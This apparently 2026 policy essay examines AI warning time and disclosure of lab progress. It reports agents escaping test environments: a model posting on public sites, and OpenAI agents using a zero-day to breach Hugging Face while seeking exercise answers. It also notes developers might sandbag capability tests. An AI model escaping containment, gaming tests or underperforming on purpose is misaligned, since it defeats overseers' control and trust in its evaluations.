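*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who can get it. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails to a company's employees to steal secret files. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open the files. It can reduce the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones.

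In Bernardi and colleagues' account, a society adapts by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Openness and gradual release help mainly with identifying risks. Bernardi and colleagues note that even when people understand a risk, those who need to act may not know what to do, or may lack the money, skills or authority to do it, and some measures need countries to cooperate. Most countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

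People sometimes do prepare. Before AI systems that find software flaws had spread widely, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on protecting infrastructure against them.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a dangerous capability is usually expensive, but matching it soon gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At that pace, a capability that initially cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years. Toner therefore thinks governments can't keep a given capability from terrorists indefinitely without increasingly intrusive surveillance. She wants governments to strengthen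 defences while only a few companies have the capability.

The length of the buffer is

date when bad actors can get the capability − date of clear warning

People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. A good forecast can start the buffer before the capability exists. Toner thought this had already happened for biological weapons when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats.

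Secrecy about a capability can shorten the time others have to prepare before it spreads. If a company hides a capability for four months and its rivals still develop it on schedule, everyone else loses four months of preparation. If the rivals need to study the released product first, hiding it also delays the spread, and outsiders may lose no preparation time.

The time needed depends on the response. If the buffer in cybersecurity matches Barry's open-weight lag of six to seven months, a competent software maker can fix many flaws before it ends. But a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would be in force by then only if legislators passed it about a year before the first model had the capability.

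Toner accepts that adaptation could fail, because several new threats might arrive within a few years or defences might be too hard to build. She is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience with machines more capable than themselves. In that case the buffer may not exist, since a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

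### What OpenAI did with nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this was meant to leave time between releases to study the risks and benefits of larger models.

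OpenAI used the time for research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, four universities and research centres studied whether people believed the model's text, how extremists could misuse it, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output. The company also testified in Congress and discussed publication norms with other AI organisations.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. The small increase from the August version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers showed they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse in practice.

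The main defence was a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had said in August that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Lower accuracy can produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of the texts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then in every 10,000 texts it would catch 95 of the 100 artificial ones but also flag 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. OpenAI accepted that the detector wasn't good enough to use alone.

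Other people also shortened the buffer. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET describes an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy but later decided against it. Two computer scientists from Brown University published a full-sized copy that August, so the planned nine months were closer to six.

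The lack of misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, because no wave of misuse followed the Brown release either. By the stricter test, GPT-2's staged release produced useful research and a weak defence, but no binding rules. It also gave OpenAI practice in releasing a model in stages.

A developer can also lose control of the release schedule much sooner. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the parameters 12 days after the service opened.

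### How long did governments take after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a much more visible warning to governments. Italy's privacy regulator acted first, temporarily blocking the service four months later under existing data-protection law. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and built on synthetic media rules the government had written before ChatGPT came out.

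In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up a public institute to test advanced models. This was important because governments had few staff who could evaluate such systems. But the institute had no legal power to demand access, and Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had not received frontier models before release, reportedly in part because coordinating with several countries' institutes was difficult. Companies later let it test some models before release. Further summits in Seoul and Paris produced promises that nobody could enforce.

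A government can also undo preparations it has already made. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on some large training runs. His successor rescinded it in January 2025, so those reporting duties did not apply to later models.

Binding laws took much longer. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and legislators expanded its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026.

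ChatGPT probably made all of these measures easier to pass. Still, the fastest response with legal force, which concerned personal data, came from a regulator that already had the authority it needed. Governments took about a year to set up new institutions, and most new binding laws took longer.

### The warnings of 2026

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several incidents that policymakers largely ignored before July 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in an operation. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites, but the account was deep in a 244-page system card.

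On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump responded to the growing ability of new models by ordering federal agencies to set up voluntary testing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this framework for mandatory licensing.

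Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes it as the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems that the public couldn't yet use. The agents used a zero-day vulnerability to get out of the test and were looking for the answers to the hacking exercises OpenAI had given them.

Toner pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the government tied its tests to release dates, so it missed the extensive use of new models inside companies. Officials had prepared for a dangerous product launch, but the danger came earlier, while companies were using the models internally.

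The table measures delays from the first public event, or from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July in the case of the breach.

| Event | Response | Delay | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italy temporarily blocks the service | 4 months | Existing law |
| ChatGPT | China's generative AI rules take effect | 8½ months | Partly |
| ChatGPT | British summit and testing institute | 11 months | No |
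| ChatGPT | EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 months | Yes |
| ChatGPT | California's frontier law takes effect | 37 months | No |
| Mythos, April 2026 | US order on voluntary testing | 8 weeks | Unclear |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | AI Kill Switch bill introduced | 2 days | Unclear |
| Hugging Face breach | EU delay of high-risk duties takes effect | 6 days | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI announces a training pause | 4 weeks | No |
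| Hugging Face breach | Voluntary White House accord | 10 weeks | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Illinois audits begin | 17 months | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach | Binding federal law | None after 4½ months | Bills pending |

### Who responded to the breach?

Companies moved fastest. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, although it was also worried about its next model's hacking ability. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three similar incidents. It then paused some of its riskier training environments. These measures count as preparation because they changed how the companies ran dangerous systems. But each company chose when to pause and resume, and OpenAI needed another pause in September after a new failure.

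The first bill in Congress came quickly but might not have covered the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside "structured testing", but the breach involved OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. In late November, the bill was still in committee.

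Illinois already had a stronger law. The governor signed it on 6 July, before the public knew about the breach, and it was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The audits start in 2028, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that legislators had moved the law's effective date back from 2027. At 14 ECI points a year, public models would gain 21 points between the signing and the start of the audits, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but Transformer notes that they won't have to judge whether the plan is any good.

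The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU had begun this change well before July, so it wasn't a reaction to the breach. Officials had known the original deadline for two years, but the technical standards that companies needed were late.

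In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord calling for internal controls and outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House task force told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the companies comply, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord has no legal force, so they could also stop cooperating.

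By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would give the government power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Its emergency powers would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

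California law requires reports on internal use, but according to Transformer, a single adviser reviews them.

Political interest in AI has grown. In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus and cited the breach, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). In the midterm elections, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. This suggests that many were reacting to buildings, power bills and water use near their homes, and such concern may not lead to defences against the most capable models.

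### The dispute about fire alarms

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that people who wait for a clear signal before preparing for AGI will wait too long. He begins with an experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. He thinks this is because people don't want to look foolish by panicking while others seem calm.

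A fire alarm solves this problem even though most alarms are false. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. Yudkowsky thinks no event before AGI will do the same, because experts will always be able to explain any such event away. After a computer wins at chess or Go, they can say the game was easier than people thought.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts would recognise the last stages before a breakthrough. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Someone outside the leading project would have known even less. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered.

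People who put more hope in visible shocks often cite Sputnik. *Warning shots* points out that Congress passed a major education law less than a year after the satellite's launch, and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. On this view, officials may already have the relevant facts, and a shock shows them why those facts matter. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, calls the Hugging Face breach a warning to act on before something worse happens.

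The two sides are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky asks what would convince everyone that AGI is close. The breach didn't convince everyone of that, but it made it much harder to deny that AI agents can escape a test and harm another company. Governments can require better containment without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

The evidence so far supports both Yudkowsky's claim that warnings remain open to argument and his critics' claim that a concrete incident gets more attention than a chart. It is still hard to predict which incident will matter. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a report that a bipartisan group of senators began work on a bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July breach received attention partly because the companies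 stressed its importance. If so, policymakers still depend on developers to tell them what to worry about.

Waiting for a larger shock is also dangerous. An article in Lawfare warns that a government without enough technical staff could overreact to the next sudden advance or be unable to act. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. Similarly, an AI incident would be more useful as an alarm if officials had already agreed what to do.

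### South Korea and Britain before COVID-19

South Korea's pandemic preparations show how much such agreement can matter. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease like COVID-19, killed 38 people there. The country then changed its rules to let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 health officials rehearsed how they would respond if a family returned from China with an unknown form of pneumonia. South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and authorised a test 15 days later.

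Britain had also rehearsed for a severe influenza pandemic. In 2016 officials ran a simulation called Exercise Cygnus, found specific weaknesses in the country's plans, and concluded that the plans were inadequate. By 2020, more than three years later, the government still hadn't carried out many of the recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

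Comparing two countries can't show that an earlier shock caused the difference, since they also differed in many other ways. South Korea's experience was also unusually relevant, because the next threat was a similar virus. An AI company's next model may be dangerous in ways the last incident didn't suggest. But South Korea had given regulators their powers before the emergency, whereas Britain had identified problems and not finished fixing them.

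### When is more warning worth having?

People have used warning time best when they knew exactly what to fix and already had the authority to fix it. The software makers in Project Glasswing could repair their own code, South Korea's regulators could approve tests without waiting for a new law, and OpenAI could stop its own training runs.

People have more often wasted warning time when preparing required a new law, when companies had to bear the cost of protecting others, or when officials were busy with something more urgent. Publicity can overcome some of this resistance, as the bills of late 2026 suggest, but it doesn't remove the delay between passing a law and enforcing it.

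Ending secrecy about capabilities would therefore help some groups much more than others. With four more months' notice of a model's hacking ability, a software maker could find and patch many flaws. A legislature starting from nothing would probably still be drafting its bill after four months. It would gain more from the same notice if it had already given a regulator staff and emergency powers, with rules for when to use them.

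## Can progress be made visible without publishing the methods?

A software maker who wants four months' notice of a model's hacking ability doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. The developer should therefore be able to give most of the useful warning while keeping its methods secret, as Bostrom suggested.

It is hard to show progress without revealing the methods, because the best evidence of how fast a company is improving its models often includes what it changed to improve them. In 2026, companies, evaluators and legislators tried several arrangements to address this problem. The arrangements differ in who gets information, how soon they get it and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

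### METR's redacted report

METR's assessment of Anthropic went furthest toward making progress visible without publishing the methods. ETV Bharat reports that METR gave Anthropic a full version of its report, about 100 pages long, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

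The public got the conclusions just a week after METR finished its work, and rivals learned little from them about the methods. Only METR could compare the conclusions with the data. According to Lorica, even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended partly on figures that Anthropic supplied.

METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions prevented one. METR admitted that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

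McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other developers a roadmap "would make the risks METR is worried about worse". He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still assessing, and promised that in the coming weeks the company would provide its own analysis of its pace.

His argument is reasonable for the causes of the speedup, but weaker for measurements of it. A dated list of test scores would let readers check the pace without showing rivals how to match it. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's log-perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information. In a comment quoted by thezvi, he argues that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI published its own.

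How much a company needs to redact from an outside review depends on what the reviewer is investigating. In early 2026, METR reviewed internal models at four companies to assess whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, METR reported no redactions that were important to its conclusions. A reviewer can discuss whether a company monitors its agents properly without explaining how it trained them, but explaining why research has sped up comes much closer to describing the research itself. The public will therefore probably learn more from outside reviews about safety than about the pace of progress.

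### The two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. So it matters a great deal whether the speedup is well below twofold or close to it.

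The public version of the August report left out the private version's estimate of just below two, so its readers could not tell that the company might be almost at its threshold.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, and METR's finding that the public version understated the acceleration came out on 5 November. That was 113 days after the period ended, long enough for a company progressing at 1.9 times the usual 15 ECI points a year to gain almost nine points.

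Even with METR's report, people have to judge whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks it already has. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has been crossed, so an outside reviewer can object in public but can't overrule the company.

METR had already concluded, in its original review of the February risk report, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reached that conclusion with more evidence than ordinary readers had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the extra material Anthropic had provided: an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions in the staff survey. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version.

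Companies sometimes disclose things that make them look bad. The August report revealed that Anthropic had run chats with contractors without its usual filters against biological weapons. The Next Web considers this the most serious item in the report, and notes that most of the press led with something else.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who visits for eleven weeks can miss what happens during the rest of the year. In September Amodei proposed that companies host outside evaluators permanently and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

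The companies offered less generous terms at first. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Ideas for preventing this included having a company employee watch evaluators work and barring them from working at two AI companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

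Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels.

| Level | What evaluators see | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
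| 2 | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much as at level 2 | METR |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the permitted redactions fall into narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If the full list is about that short, these terms would have required Anthropic to leave much more in the November report. That report doesn't test the new terms, however, because the work behind it was, according to McCandlish, a separate project that began well before them.

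CNA reports that METR can't see the model architecture at all. If a new network design caused a sudden improvement, METR could measure the improvement but would have trouble explaining it.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. METR has less power than those inspectors, because it is there by invitation, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, and they can order it to change. But American bank inspectors generally have to keep their findings confidential, so the public could learn more from METR than it does from them.

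Barring evaluators from working at two companies would protect secrets but make the companies harder to compare. An evaluator who has seen several developers' internal models can say which developer is ahead and whether all of them have sped up. If each evaluator knows only one company, nobody outside can make that comparison unless the companies publish scores on a common scale.

### What companies measure themselves

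Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it without supervision. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that no area had reached full autonomy.

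Rivals can't learn much about training methods from this index, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic used its own categories and acknowledges the risk of letting AI systems judge work done by AI. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks, mostly routine ones, the company might speed up only slightly.

Anthropic has urged other companies to publish similar figures regularly. Even a flawed index could reveal a change of pace if a company calculated it the same way every few months. Unlike scores for models on sale, the index could also cover systems the company never intends to release.

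### A shared limit on log-perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how good their models may become, measured partly by log-perplexity. Developers would set a first limit and specify the safety work they must complete before anyone exceeds it. His example of such work is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. After completing the work, developers could move on to another limit with its own condition. He also wants them to agree on how to test the next generation of models by the time anyone first uses them, including internally.

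Log-perplexity is attractive because it reflects algorithmic progress as well as hardware. A limit on training compute would weaken each year as methods improved. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus prefers log-perplexity to compute for this reason, speaking for himself in a comment that thezvi quotes. Publishing the score also reveals little about how a developer achieved it. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its scores would show competitors where it stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

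Altman backed the idea and, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, linked it to the safety standards companies had promised in the White House accord. But Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify how developers would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

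Comparing companies is a technical problem with a partial solution. Microsoft's 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because both companies used the same tokens and test text. For companies with different tokens, Suleyman's suggestion of measuring error per byte amounts to

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has a log-perplexity of 0.80 on the same text with tokens that average 4.4 bytes. That is 0.274 bits per byte for the first model and 0.262 for the second, so the second model predicts the text better despite its worse log-perplexity.

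This corrects for tokens but not for the choice of text. OpenAI uses its own code, which may suit models trained on similar code. If OpenAI published the text, some of it could end up in training data and make later models look better than they are. An independent organisation could keep a test text secret and run every company's model on it, but it would need access to models that companies guard closely.

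A limit would also give developers near it a reason to want a worse test score, whereas they normally try to get the best one they can. They could submit an earlier version of the model or argue for an unusual test text. Deliberate underperformance is harder to check for than memorised answers, because a poor score looks the same whether or not the developer intended it.

A lab could legally get around the limit through post-training, because log-perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning. This may be why Pachocki wants the limits to include other measurements. PYMNTS reports a different objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. This is true but less serious, since Pachocki uses the score to anticipate new abilities and doesn't claim that it measures truthfulness.

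Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, limits set at equal intervals of the score would allow larger and larger jumps in capability between them.

A common limit would stop the leading developer first, and the others could catch up while it waited. If they all then met the safety condition at about the same time, they would resume from nearly the same position. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors who know they are close are most tempted to cut back on safety. Later limits would have to follow soon enough to prevent a race between them.

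### Will Anthropic publish its scores?

thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their log-perplexity too. He thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the change from one model to the next within a company is more informative at first. He adds that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities but hasn't proposed a specific alternative. Cotra also hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI.

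American securities law may have discouraged Anthropic from publishing a revealing score. The company sold shares to the public in November, and thezvi reports that its quiet period, when a company limits public statements that could influence buyers of its new shares, lasts until 14 December. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if the filing for a share sale contained false statements or left out important facts. If Anthropic published such a score now, investors could ask why it had not been in the filing.

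thezvi isn't sure how serious this risk is. Microsoft's shares also trade publicly and it still published a score, but it had no recent share sale to defend. The quiet period can explain a few weeks of silence. The risk under Section 11 lasts longer, and companies that plan to sell shares could reduce it by including such measurements in the filing from the start.

thezvi quotes the filing's statement that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors can't treat Amodei's essay as a forecast of what Anthropic will do.

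### What the law requires

Companies can withdraw from all these arrangements, but legal duties are harder to escape. METR's *Notes* include a guide for laboratory staff on the rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of the three sets of rules in the table requires a developer to publish test scores for a model it keeps inside the company.

| Rules | Do they cover unreleased models? | Who gets the information? |
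|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, through safety plans and summaries of risk from internal use | The public gets the plans; state officials get the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely on California's pattern | The public gets safety plans; a state office gets incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, if the developer intends to sell in the EU; probably not if the model stays internal | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |

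SB 53 applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally, but may redact trade secrets from it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

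These summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They don't have to include the pace of the company's research, so a developer that had doubled its pace and judged the risk low could probably comply without mentioning the change.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess risks throughout a model's development and give the AI Office a detailed report by the time the model reaches the market. But the Act covers models that developers supply to others, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover a model that a company used only to do its own AI research,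 even though that might be the model outsiders most needed to know about.

SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who handle the risk of serious safety incidents if those staff tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger to the public. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law's whistleblower section doesn't protect staff who go to the press, and it may not cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety. An employee who knew only that research had sped up would have to explain why that was dangerous. EU whistleblower rules protect a wider range of workers, but mainly when they report breaches of the law.

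Lawsuits can also make progress visible, because they can force a company to hand over internal documents, some of which may become public at trial, though usually too late to serve as a warning. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The state cited the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

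### Comparing the options

| Arrangement | Early warning | Help to rivals | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | None before release | Least, though rivals may overestimate the company and hurry | Nobody outside |
| The company publishes its own scores | Good if it includes unreleased models | Some, because they see how far ahead it is | Nobody outside, unless an independent body can run the test |
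| Confidential reports to officials | For officials only | Very little | Officials, if they have the staff |
| Outside review with redactions | Good on the overall pace, at the time of each review | Little | The reviewer |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially continuous | Little, unless they take secrets elsewhere | The evaluators |
| Full publication of methods | Good on what is possible, poor on what the company has built | Most | Anyone with enough computing power |

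Publishing every method would be a poor way to warn people. AlphaGo's current rating would have been more informative to Lee Sedol than its published method, and less useful to rival programmers. Full publication is also hard to verify when methods work only at large scale, because few people outside the leading companies could repeat the experiments.

Confidential reports protect secrets well, but hospitals and software makers get no warning unless officials pass the information on. Only one adviser reads California's reports, so even the officials may not get much warning.

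A company could combine the better features of several arrangements by publishing a score for each internal model when training ends, letting an embedded evaluator confirm that the company ran the test properly, and explaining the causes of any acceleration only to officials. If Anthropic had done this with Model 2, outsiders would have seen its score in the summer instead of November.

The main drawback is that rivals would learn how far behind they were. This shouldn't speed them up much when the model is close to the expected trend. The company that publishes first also bears the disadvantage alone until others follow, which is an argument for a legal duty to publish that applies to all companies at once.
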